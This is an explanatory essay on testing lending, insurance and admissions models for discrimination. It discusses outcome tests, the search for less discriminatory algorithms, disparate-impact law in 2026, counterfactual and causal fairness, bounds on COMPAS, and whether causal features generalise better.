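The raw gap is 20 percentage points. If the lender had approved black applicants at the white rate in each row, it would have approved 65% of them. The difference in risk therefore accounts for 15 points, and the other 5 come from treating people of equal risk differently.

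If the test measured risk by the lender's own score, every lender would pass, because people with the same score get the same price by construction. Actual repayment is a better measure, but nobody observes it for people the lender refused. Gillis proposes that the regulator list the characteristics that count as fair grounds for charging more, then check whether borrowers who match on those characteristics pay different prices.

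A regulator can also ask whether a new model widens or narrows the gap between groups compared with the old way of lending. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main American regulator of consumer lending, published such a comparison by the lender Upstart, whose model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Those overall figures don't show how each group fared, which a fair-lending test has to establish. Gillis acknowledges that the old way of lending is a low standard and suggests raising it over time.

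### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If a gap in outcomes remains, the company may be able to reduce it without doing its job any worse. In an American disparate impact case, a plaintiff can win by showing that an equally effective practice would leave a smaller gap, even after the company has justified its own practice. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) calls this part of the law a "legal backwater" and argues that learned models should revive it, because there are usually many models of nearly equal accuracy.

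This happens because features overlap. Suppose years at the same address and years in the same job predict repayment equally well. A formula can use either, or both, with almost no loss of accuracy. But if one group moves house more often because more of its members rent, a formula based on years in the job will refuse fewer of them. With hundreds of overlapping features, a lender has a huge number of such choices, and ordinary training doesn't take into account who gains or loses from them. Two equally accurate models might each wrongly refuse 200 good borrowers, of whom 150 belong to a minority group under one model and 90 under the other.

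Let L(f) be the error of a model f, D(f) the gap it produces between groups, and L* the lowest error the company has achieved. The search is for the model with the smallest D(f) among all those for which

L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the company must accept. In practice, developers can train many models with different features and settings. They can also train a model to minimise L(f) + λD(f) and increase λ until the loss of accuracy becomes too large. They should then check the winner on fresh data, since the best of several hundred models may owe its small gap to luck.

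Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm doesn't require anyone to explain a feature. Grimmelmann and Westreich's fictional court objected to leaving this search to the plaintiffs. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes that the company make reasonable efforts to search, and suggests that alternatives exist "in nearly all cases" where an algorithm has a disparate impact.

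That seems plausible for lending and hiring, where even the best models make many mistakes and can make different ones. It would not hold for a model that was almost always right, because any equally accurate model would have to make nearly the same predictions. The number of alternatives also depends heavily on ε. A bank that accepts no loss of accuracy will find few, and no statistical method can determine how much loss is reasonable.

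Lenders have done some outcome testing for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and Bogen (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending. They found that lenders share a minimum level of anti-discrimination practice that other industries largely lack, but vary widely in how they test for disparities and search for alternatives. Firms did this work mainly because regulators examined them.

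### Whether a gap has a legitimate cause

A disparity does not by itself show whether its cause is legitimate. More accurate pricing can raise one group's premiums relative to another's, as the FTC's figures on credit scores showed. An insurer can fairly object to any test that treats the resulting gap as proof of discrimination.

Supporters of outcome testing can answer that they do not treat it that way. In the loan example, they would ask the lender about the 5 points that risk does not explain rather than the full 20. They also don't need to settle the cause of the gap if another model predicts just as well with a smaller one, because the extra disparity serves no business purpose.

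Outcome testing works only if everyone agrees on what makes two people comparable, which Gillis calls "essentially a normative question". If the regulator includes credit scores among the traits that make borrowers comparable, and past discrimination lowered some people's scores, the test will allow the effects of that discrimination. The same problem arises with the Berkeley figures, because an outcome test can't determine whether an auditor should compare applicants within departments.

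Outcome testing still raises the questions that defenders of causal paths ask, but it makes them more manageable because a regulator has to argue about a short list of grounds for comparison rather than hundreds of features. Features outside the list can stay in the model as long as they do not create a large gap in outcomes, so a lender could use rent payments without first proving why they predict repayment.

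Outcome tests also miss a kind of unfairness. Pennsylvania's regulator objected to a surcharge for missing records. If data vendors' failures affect every group equally, that surcharge creates no disparity and passes an outcome test, and only a requirement to give reasons would expose it.

### The law in late 2026

The US federal government has largely withdrawn from this kind of testing. Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stopped examining national banks for disparate impact. That December, the Justice Department removed it from its civil-rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.

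The largest change for lenders is to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the official text, *12 CFR Part 1002*. The CFPB made the rule effective on 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted its proposal unchanged.

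Courts may yet overturn the rule. The National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a suit filed on 29 October by the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second challenge. Agencies also cannot repeal statutes. The 1991 Civil Rights Act wrote disparate impact into employment law, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims if the plaintiff can identify a policy that caused the disparity. Private plaintiffs can still sue under both laws. But if examinations were the main reason lenders tested their models, as Black and Bogen found, many lenders may now test less.

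Some states are stepping up enforcement as the federal government retreats. Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*, reports that California's legislature passed a bill to let the state do so in lending and housing.

For insurers, the most important state law is Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021. It restricts the use of outside consumer data, and algorithms that use it, when they lead to unfair discrimination. A violation requires a correlation with a protected class and a disproportionately negative outcome that exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with losses and costs. The law tests outcomes but lets insurers defend a practice by its predictive value. Colorado's insurance division first wrote governance rules for life insurers and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. In 2023 it also published a draft testing rule for life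 insurance. Insurers would have estimated applicants' race from names and addresses, and a significant gap in approvals of five percentage points or more would have triggered a closer look at individual variables, so the outcome test would have determined which inputs needed an explanation.

New York's Department of Financial Services set out a similar sequence in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (July 2024). An insurer that uses outside data or AI should first check for a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it finds one, it should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then search for a less discriminatory alternative. The letter is guidance on existing law.

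The nearest European counterpart is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. Gillis welcomed the 2021 proposal because it required developers to test systems before and after release and let them use protected characteristics to detect bias. The final Act kept both features, with strict conditions on the use of sensitive data. It classes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, but not car insurance. The Act requires developers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it sets no numerical limit on disparities and does not expressly require a search for less discriminatory alternatives. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

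## Whether the effect of race or sex can be isolated

To work out what a man who pays $390 would have paid as a woman, the insurer changed the value of A, the variable for sex, in its equations and recalculated everything that depends on it. Every path-based test takes a similar step, which makes sense only if a person's sex can change while the rest of the model stays as it is. The answer is also right only if the equations include every important common cause. Critics have attacked both assumptions.

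### What sex consists of

Path-specific effects depend on modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph represents a separate mechanism that can change without affecting the others. To find the $20 that sex adds to the premium through occupation, the insurer imagines women with men's typical jobs and assumes that their mileage and what it means to be a woman would stay the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that modularity fails for sex and race. A cause exists separately from its effect and comes before it, as a thrown rock comes before a broken window. But hydrogen and oxygen atoms do not cause a water molecule in this way, because the molecule consists of them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such relations constitutive, and think many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

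They explain the idea with religion. Suppose an analyst draws arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the Pope's infallibility and other practices, then replaces Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue. Modularity implies that being Catholic would keep its meaning and its other effects even if every Catholic made this change. One Catholic can skip Mass without changing the religion, but if all Catholics went to synagogue instead, Catholicism would be a different religion.

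In the Berkeley case, an analyst can isolate the direct effect of sex on admission by imagining that everyone applies to mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that "math is a male-y thing". More men apply, and admissions staff associate the subject with men. In a world where women applied as often as men, being a woman would mean something different, so they doubt that the treatment of women there can show whether the real Berkeley discriminates.

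They also ask why a direct effect of sex is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational or unkind, but few people would want a law against it. That would change if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. So the direct effect is discriminatory because of the patterns set aside as indirect effects in the graph. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) makes a similar point about experiments that send employers matching résumés from Greg and Jamal. Nobody runs these experiments with Katie and Claire, though preferring one of those names would be just as irrational.

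This is a good explanation of why sex discrimination matters, but it does not establish that sex discrimination is impossible to measure. An auditor might detect a preference for men by changing the sex entered on a form, even if explaining why the preference is wrong requires social history. The modularity argument is strongest against large imaginary changes, such as giving all women men's jobs. Changing one applicant's file does not change the social meaning of sex. Some failures of modularity are ordinary mistakes in the graph. If men drive further because more of them have driving jobs, the analyst can add an arrow from occupation to mileage. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that adding arrows does not help when a feature is part of the category itself. They suggest drawing diagrams of what constitutes a category, but do not develop this into a test that an auditor could run.

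Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what an auditor is supposed to change in a counterfactual about a person's race. If races do not exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct defined by ancestry, appearance and relations of power, it is doubtful that an auditor can change it for one person alone. The remaining option, treating race as a biological trait, fits the mathematics of counterfactuals, but they reject it as scientifically outdated.

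Their other objection applies on any theory of race. Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000, applies for a loan that the lender would grant to someone earning $60,000. Would the lender have approved her if she had not been Latina? The answer is no if her income stays the same, and yes if she would have earned $60,000. The answer therefore depends on which imaginary world counts as most similar to the real one, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt there is a neutral way to choose. Counterfactual fairness lets a feature change only if race affects it, but somebody still has to decide which features race affects. Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to state such choices openly, along with the theory of race behind them.

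### Perceptions, components and signals

Some researchers avoid the problem by studying the decision-maker's perception of race instead of the applicant's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose this in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. An experimenter cannot change an applicant's race but can change the name on a résumé, and so change what an employer believes about the applicant's race. In a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner dates the start of the treatment to the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the person's race, so the analyst can hold fixed whatever came earlier, such as education.

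This experiment is clear, but it leaves out the past. Greiner says the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for what happened before that moment. The law typically does not hold an employer responsible for earlier discrimination by others that left some applicants with less education. But if a university gave women's teams less money because female students showed less interest in sport, we might not allow it, since stereotyping probably shaped that interest.

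A further difficulty with automated systems is that if an insurer's model never receives race, there is no perception of race to change. Every such model would pass the test, even one that had learned to use postcode as a substitute for race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether perceived race can be isolated either. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, they discuss research by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged black and white arrestees at similar rates when the charges and the number of prior arrests were the same. Such studies estimate

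E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)],

where Y is the charging decision, b and w stand for a prosecutor's perception that the arrestee is black or white, and x is the rest of the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that x means the same thing in both terms. A prosecutor who believes that black people face a higher risk of arrest may find a clean record surprising for a black arrestee and ordinary for a white one. An arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn, would be more surprising for the white arrestee. Matching the files therefore makes the two people alike in one respect and different in another.

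They accept that researchers can test for discrimination, but they argue that anyone who chooses what to hold fixed is also deciding which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. This seems milder than their 2020 position and is close to Gillis's view that comparability is a normative question.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, some of which a researcher can study separately. Dividing race this way suits automated systems better, because an element such as an address can be an input to a model. ProPublica's imaginary schoolteacher in Illinois is an example of the method, since only her address changed. However, the method does not produce a single effect of race. An auditor who measures the effects of an address and a name cannot simply add them, and still needs a reason to count each one as an element of race.

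Weinberger (2023) makes a similar criticism in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, but defends causal claims in another way. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out résumés with typically black or typically white names, and found that the names affected how many employers called back. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because people they surveyed did not recognise them as such. On Weinberger's account, a name is a signal of race, not a part of it. The experimenter changes the signal from one associated with one racial category to one associated with the other, while the category itself stays the same.

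The method is compatible with race being a social construct. For example, society decides that an original painting is worth more than a near-perfect forgery, and changing a painting's label does not change whether it is authentic. A researcher can still change the label to test whether authenticity affects the price. Weinberger adds that the law needs a test of this kind, because an employer may generally reject an applicant out of dislike but not because of race.

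Weinberger concedes that the method fails when there are too many signals to list. Researchers restaged a 2016 American presidential debate, swapping the candidates' sexes but keeping their words and gestures. Many people in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original, and some asked why he smiled so much. People may read the same smile differently in a man and a woman, so this reaction does not show that viewers had been free of bias. If the researchers changed the smiles too, they would have to decide what else to change. The method also cannot separate race from class, and Weinberger sets aside harder cases such as redlining, in which lenders use location as a proxy for race.

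A learned model at least has a finite list of inputs, but to change them all consistently, an auditor would need to know what a driver's mileage, postcode and credit score would have been if the driver had been of another race. Working that out requires the same equations as a counterfactual fairness test. Weinberger's method is therefore convincing for a system that reads names, but adds little for one that sets prices using hundreds of ordinary features.

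### How a hidden cause changes the verdict

Even if everyone agreed on what it means to change someone's sex in a model, the same records could fit causal graphs that imply different conclusions about the effect of sex. Suppose a university has only two departments, mathematics and history, and half of the applicants of each sex apply to each department. Mathematics admits 60% of both its male and female applicants, and history admits 50% of both. If sex, department and admission are the only variables that matter, the direct effect of sex is zero.

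Now add ability, which the university did not record. (Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, includes unrecorded aptitude in one version of the Berkeley graph.) Half of the applicants of each sex are strong. Men choose a department regardless of ability, but only the strong women apply to mathematics, and the others all choose history. History ignores both ability and sex. The figures for mathematics might then be:

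| Applicants to mathematics | Strong | Weak | Strong applicants admitted | Weak applicants admitted | All admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 50 | 50 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 100 women | 100 | 0 | 60% | None applied | 60% |

The university's records look the same as before, but a strong woman's chance is now 20 points lower than a strong man's. Suppose the department would also have lowered a weak woman's chance by 20 points. Averaged over both departments, the direct path then lowers women's chances by 10 points. The path through choice of department offsets this by raising them 10 points, because strong women all choose mathematics, where ability counts.

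If the women who applied to mathematics had been weaker than the men, equal admission rates would have hidden a bias in women's favour. No number of additional records of the same kind would reveal this bias. To check for it, the university would have to measure applicants' ability or run an experiment, such as submitting identical applications under different names.

The total effect of sex is zero in both versions of the example. A hidden cause of both department and admission changes how the effect divides between the paths, but not the average total, as long as nothing hidden also affects sex. Rules that allow some paths and forbid others are therefore especially vulnerable to this kind of error.

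### Allowing for hidden causes

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a result. It goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply it to counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, starting with the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues had used.

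Their first model has no hidden causes. In it, race affects earlier grades and admission-test scores, and grades affect scores. They subtract what the model explains from each student's grades and scores, then predict first-year results from the remainders. If the model is right, the predictions are counterfactually fair.

They then suppose that a hidden cause gives the two remainders a correlation of p. For each value of p, they refit the equations, calculate the grades and scores each student would have had with a different race, and run these through the original predictor. With no hidden cause, the predictions would not change. They measure unfairness as the average squared change,

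(1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − ŷ′ᵢ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for student i and ŷ′ᵢ is the prediction for the same student with a different race.

In general, nobody can estimate p from the data. An auditor can instead plot unfairness against p and ask experts which values are plausible, or find the smallest p that would make the unfairness unacceptable. When hidden causes may link more than two features, the auditor can use a computer to search for the pattern of correlations, below a chosen limit, that produces the most unfairness. Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on a survey of British health-service staff.

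In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit in the model caused the jump and numerical instability caused the final climb, so the ends of the curve may have little to do with fairness. At every value of p they tried, the fair predictor scored as less unfair than two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without. But they scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, rather than by changing anyone's race, so an ordinary model could score badly just for differing from the fair predictor.

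The method also assumes that every arrow in the graph is correct and varies only the hidden correlations. If the arrows are correct, a company that claims its model is fair can use the method to state how much hidden confounding there could be without making the claim false.

### Bounds on the COMPAS scores

An auditor can also calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest values of an effect that are consistent with the data. In the university example, nobody knows how many of the half of women who chose history would have been admitted to mathematics. If none would have been, the mathematics admission rate for all women would be 30%, and if all would have been, it would be 80%. The same limits apply to men, so the direct effect of sex in mathematics lies between −50 and +50 points. These bounds contain the true effect of −20 points, but they are too wide to be of much use.

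Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) developed an algorithm to compute bounds for any counterfactual measure of fairness. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, they test it on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

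The algorithm first searches the data for patterns of independence and lists the causal graphs that could have produced them. The analyst deletes any graph that contradicts background knowledge, such as one in which a criminal record affects a person's age. For each remaining graph, the algorithm samples complete models, including the hidden causes, that could have generated the data, and calculates the effect in each model. It then reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

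The sampling is feasible because a hidden cause needs only a limited number of values to reproduce any pattern in the data. With four yes-or-no variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges contained the true effects.

For COMPAS, Rho and colleagues reduced every variable to two values. The outcome was a score above 5 out of 10, and the mediators were the seriousness of the charge and whether the defendant had more than two prior offences. They divided each gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts, the last of which comes from shared causes. In percentage points, the parts contribute as follows:

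| Comparison | Gap in high scores | Direct part | Indirect part | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants minus others | 25.4 | 0 by assumption | 0 by assumption | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20.2 | −45.1 to −3.3 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Men minus women | 6.3 | 0 by assumption | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

An auditor would learn almost nothing from the result for race, even though its range is only 4.2 points wide. Rho and colleagues' final graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, so the whole gap has to be spurious. The range is the raw gap of 25.4 points with a margin of error. Rho and colleagues describe the result as the increase that would follow if a person who was not black had been black. In their graph, however, changing a person's race would not change the score, and a spurious gap is a difference between different people.

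By the same assumption, COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. Rho and colleagues still consider the spurious part unfair, because an algorithm might infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against black people. This concern about proxies is reasonable, but the bounds do not test it. Nabi and Shpitser used a graph that allowed a direct effect of race and did find one in records from the same Florida county, so the choice of graph mattered more than the method of calculation.

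For age, the table suggests that being over 30 directly lowers the chance of a high score by between 3 and 45 points. Rho and colleagues also report ranges of −23.5 to 0.1 points for the direct effect of moving from under 30 to over 30, and −0.4 to 9.8 points for a differently defined effect along the same arrow. These results are hard to reconcile, so an auditor should be cautious even about the direction of the effect. For sex, both uncertain parts could be positive, negative or zero, so the auditor could conclude only that the causes of the gap are unknown.

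The true worst-case ranges are probably wider. The reported ranges leave out 5% of the sampled models, and they depend partly on the assumptions behind the sampling where the data cannot narrow the answer. Rho and colleagues also used only one graph for each attribute, and they expect wider ranges if more graphs remain possible.

Bounds are most useful when the whole range falls on one side of a legal limit, because the auditor can then reach a verdict without identifying the hidden causes. When the range crosses the limit, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. On the COMPAS figures, a company that had to show that sex has little effect on its scores would fail, and so would a defendant who had to show that the effect is large.

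## Whether causal features predict better or treat people more fairly

A causal requirement might be worth having even if nobody can isolate the effect of race or sex. Its supporters often add that models built on causes keep working when circumstances change, are harder to game and treat people more fairly. These are claims about results, so evidence can at least partly settle them.

### Why a model built on causes should last

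Driving long distances should lead to claims in Ohio as much as in California. The link between credit scores and claims is less stable, because it depends on who falls into debt and on how credit bureaus compute the score. If a recession lowers the scores of many careful drivers, an insurer that keeps its old surcharge for low scores will overcharge them, though its charge per mile will still be about right.

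More generally, let Z be all the direct causes of the target Y. If the mechanism that produces Y stays the same, so does P(Y | Z), however much an intervention changes the other variables. A model that predicts Y from Z therefore has the lowest possible worst-case error across all such interventions. This guarantee holds only if the insurer has recorded every direct cause. It also covers only the worst case, and a model with more features may do better under the milder changes that companies usually face.

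### A test on 16 prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the argument on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal features include these, plus features that plausibly affect the target and features where cause may run both ways. For a diagnosis of diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causal. They classed obesity as only arguably causal, since insulin treatment can lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes contributes to it.

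For each task, they trained models on some populations and tested them on another that the models had never seen. Five of the tasks give an idea of the range:

| Target | Population held out for testing | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting in a presidential election | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
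| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The main results come from about 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the original and the new population, allowing for statistical error. Accuracy usually falls when a model moves to a new population, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less for models with all features than for models with only causal ones. It fell less for the causal model only in the task of predicting hospital deaths, where that model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

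Anti-causal features predicted poorly by themselves, but in all five tasks that had them, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new population. Algorithms that search for relationships common to several populations did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a few features could explain the results, by dropping or adding single features and by trying 500 random subsets per task. The only exception was in predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly, where accuracy improved when the model ignored which skill the question tested, although that skill is plainly a cause.

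The strict comparison is uneven, since a hospital model with five features is bound to predict worse than one with thousands. The comparison with arguably causal features is more useful to a regulator, because an insurer could probably write a rational explanation for most of them. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) followed up the study, and its conference presentation, *When Shifts Happen*, compares the same three groups of features. With boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, accuracy in new populations was 69.9% for causal features, 76.7% for arguably causal ones and 77.0% for all features. With a standard neural network, accuracy was slightly higher for the arguably causal features than for the full set. Requiring near-certain causes therefore seems to reduce accuracy much more than requiring plausible ones, which may reduce it very little.

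### Whether the tests were too easy

Defenders of causal models reply that the tests did not include the kind of change that causal features protect against. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) measured how much each feature's relationship with the target changed between populations. In the income task, the relationships for race and place of birth changed a great deal, although Nastl and Hardt had labelled both features as causal. The relationships for many non-causal features barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden common causes had distorted the relationships.

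That explains the result well, but it doesn't help a company that must comply with a causal requirement. Nastl and Hardt could draw on years of published research and had no commercial reason to favour any feature. If they could not identify the stable causes, a lender's compliance department probably can't either.

How large a change would it take? Machlanski and colleagues simulate a target

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

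where x is a causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in the training data. The simplest case has a single r that is unrelated to x and has a variance of 1. Apart from the noise, a model with both features then has an average squared error of (1 − s)²b² in the new population, and a model with x alone has an error of s²b². If nothing changes, so that s = 1, the full model has no extra error and the causal one has b². If the non-causal relationship reverses, so that s = −1, the full model's error is 4b² and the causal model's is still b². The two are equal at s = ½. In this case, the non-causal relationship has to lose more than half its strength before leaving it out pays off.

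*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* extends the complaint to many popular test datasets, arguing that they lack harmful changes in spurious correlations. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives a typical example of a harmful correlation, in which an image model that has mostly seen cows on grass takes any animal on grass for a cow. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that a model can look reliable on average across a new population while a spurious correlation hurts its accuracy on part of it. That matters to an insurer's customers because the people in that part may have something in common. Nastl and Hardt accept that large changes favour causal features, and found the same in their own simulations, but they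 put the burden on defenders of causal features to produce real datasets where this happens.

Reddy and colleagues explain the results by hidden common causes. Suppose that each thousand miles a driver covers adds $20 to expected claims, and that driving in city traffic adds $200. Country drivers average 15,000 miles and $300 in expected claims, while city drivers average 8,000 miles and $360. A model based only on mileage could therefore give a discount for driving more. Adding whether the driver has a residents' parking permit makes the charge per mile positive again, because the permit identifies city drivers even though it causes no crashes. An insurer that removed the permit because it has no causal role would get the effect of mileage wrong.

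More recent work finds a narrower use for causal knowledge. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider a company with many old records and a few from a new population. Causal knowledge gives the company two candidate models whose expected squared errors in the new population differ by Δ. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the company needs roughly 1/Δ new records to benefit from having these candidates. With far fewer, no method can reliably provide that benefit. Δ tends to be large when the populations differ greatly, so causal knowledge helps most in those cases.

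*CAFE* (2026) reports better results for a system that builds new features with the help of an approximate causal graph. When the researchers artificially changed the data without changing the causal mechanisms, the system's performance fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the best correlation-based systems. On American census data, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its performance when the researchers moved it from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. These results are evidence for using causal knowledge in design, but they do not support banning non-causal features, because the system uses the graph only as a loose guide.

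A graph can also help developers see where a model will fail. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a lung cancer model that uses weight loss. If a health service starts screening more people, doctors will find cancers earlier, before patients lose weight, and weight loss will become a weaker predictor. They recommend choosing features case by case with such changes in mind. This seems to me a less tidy rule for regulators, but one that fits the evidence better than a general preference for causes.

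### Predicting deaths and deciding who goes home

In the 1990s Gregory Cooper and colleagues trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, using records from 78 hospitals. They wanted to find low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real, and Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, explains that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner and that hospitals considered them at very high risk and often put them in intensive care.

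Suppose that 10% of other patients die, and that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care but 20% would die at home. The model correctly estimates that P(death | asthma) = 5%, because the asthmatics in its data received intensive care. A hospital that used the model to send its lowest-risk patients home would start with the asthmatics, and without that care their risk would rise to P(death | asthma, do(home)) = 20%.

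Caruana (2022) calls the same model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care, but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. An actuary who cares only about expected cost has no reason to object to the asthma rule.

Asthma does affect a pneumonia patient's chances of survival, so a reviewer would have approved it as a causal feature, although the example is often presented as one about a spurious feature. In the example, having asthma lowers the overall risk of death because hospitals respond to it so strongly. The hospital needed a causal account of how its own decision would affect patients, which a causal account of each input does not provide.

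A demand for reasons would still have helped, because the insurance regulators' check on the direction of an effect would have flagged the asthma rule. Deleting asthma would not have been enough, since the model also learned that a history of heart disease or chest pain lowers the risk. Caruana worried that the neural network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had found.

Most car insurers are in the actuary's position, because premiums have only a modest effect on how people drive. Lenders are closer to the hospital's position. A bank that gives small loans to customers who look risky may find that they repay well, but that doesn't show that large loans to them are safe.

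### Gaming and improvement

Once people know how a model scores them, some will change their features to get a better result. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for each $1,000 of income and ten points for a certificate in personal finance, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. In past data, people with the certificate repaid more often because organised people tended to take the course. An applicant who earns $42,000 can game the model by paying $300 for the certificate, which brings her to 52 points without making her more likely to repay. Raising her income to $50,000 would also get her approved, but this would be improvement rather than gaming because she could better afford the loan.

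Two changes to a borrower's features can have the same effect on a score even if only one of them affects repayment. Whether a change affects repayment is a causal question. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that any procedure for designing models that encourage improvement has to solve a causal inference problem. Roughly, such a procedure must reward features that affect the outcome, so it could also be used to find out which of two variables causes the other, which past records alone often can't reveal.

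Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that a lender using only causal features can end up with no errors after applicants have adapted. In their example, income affects repayment, while education only reflects social background. The lender sets a demanding threshold, so that borderline applicants improve until their repayment is no longer in doubt. Applicants may benefit too, since those who game their way to a loan may later default on it.

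The proof assumes that hidden factors matter only for borderline applicants and that every borderline applicant is able to improve. An applicant who cannot find better-paid work would be refused. Góis and colleagues tested their results on synthetic data, and *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concedes that research of this kind "remains far from being applicable in real social settings".

A causal feature can also be easy to fake. Higher mileage leads to more insurance claims, but a driver can understate it. A university degree may have no effect on repayment, yet few people would spend three years on one to get a cheaper loan. The gaming argument is therefore good against features that are easy to change and have no effect on the outcome, such as the certificate, and weaker against the rest.

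### Fairness and its price

Causal features may not be fairer, as Nastl and Hardt's income task shows. The four causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth. Nastl and Hardt counted race and sex as causes because discrimination affects what people earn. They classed education and working hours as only arguably causal, partly because people need money to study. Under a strict standard that allowed only the causal features, a model would have to use legally protected characteristics and leave out education and working hours.

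Rules about causal paths avoid this problem because they limit the influence of race itself. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues, examines both rules that limit the effect of a protected attribute, such as counterfactual fairness, and rules that compare people with the same potential outcome. One rule of the second kind would require a college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted. The paper proves that policies satisfying these rules are almost always worse, by every stakeholder's standards, than some other policy the college could adopt.

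For example, suppose a college has 100 places and sees only each applicant's race and whether their test score is high or low. Sixty of the 100 white applicants and 40 of the 100 minority applicants have high scores. The difference is due to the minority applicants' worse schooling, so a third of the white high scorers would have scored low had they belonged to the minority, and nobody would have scored higher. In both groups, 90% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers would graduate.

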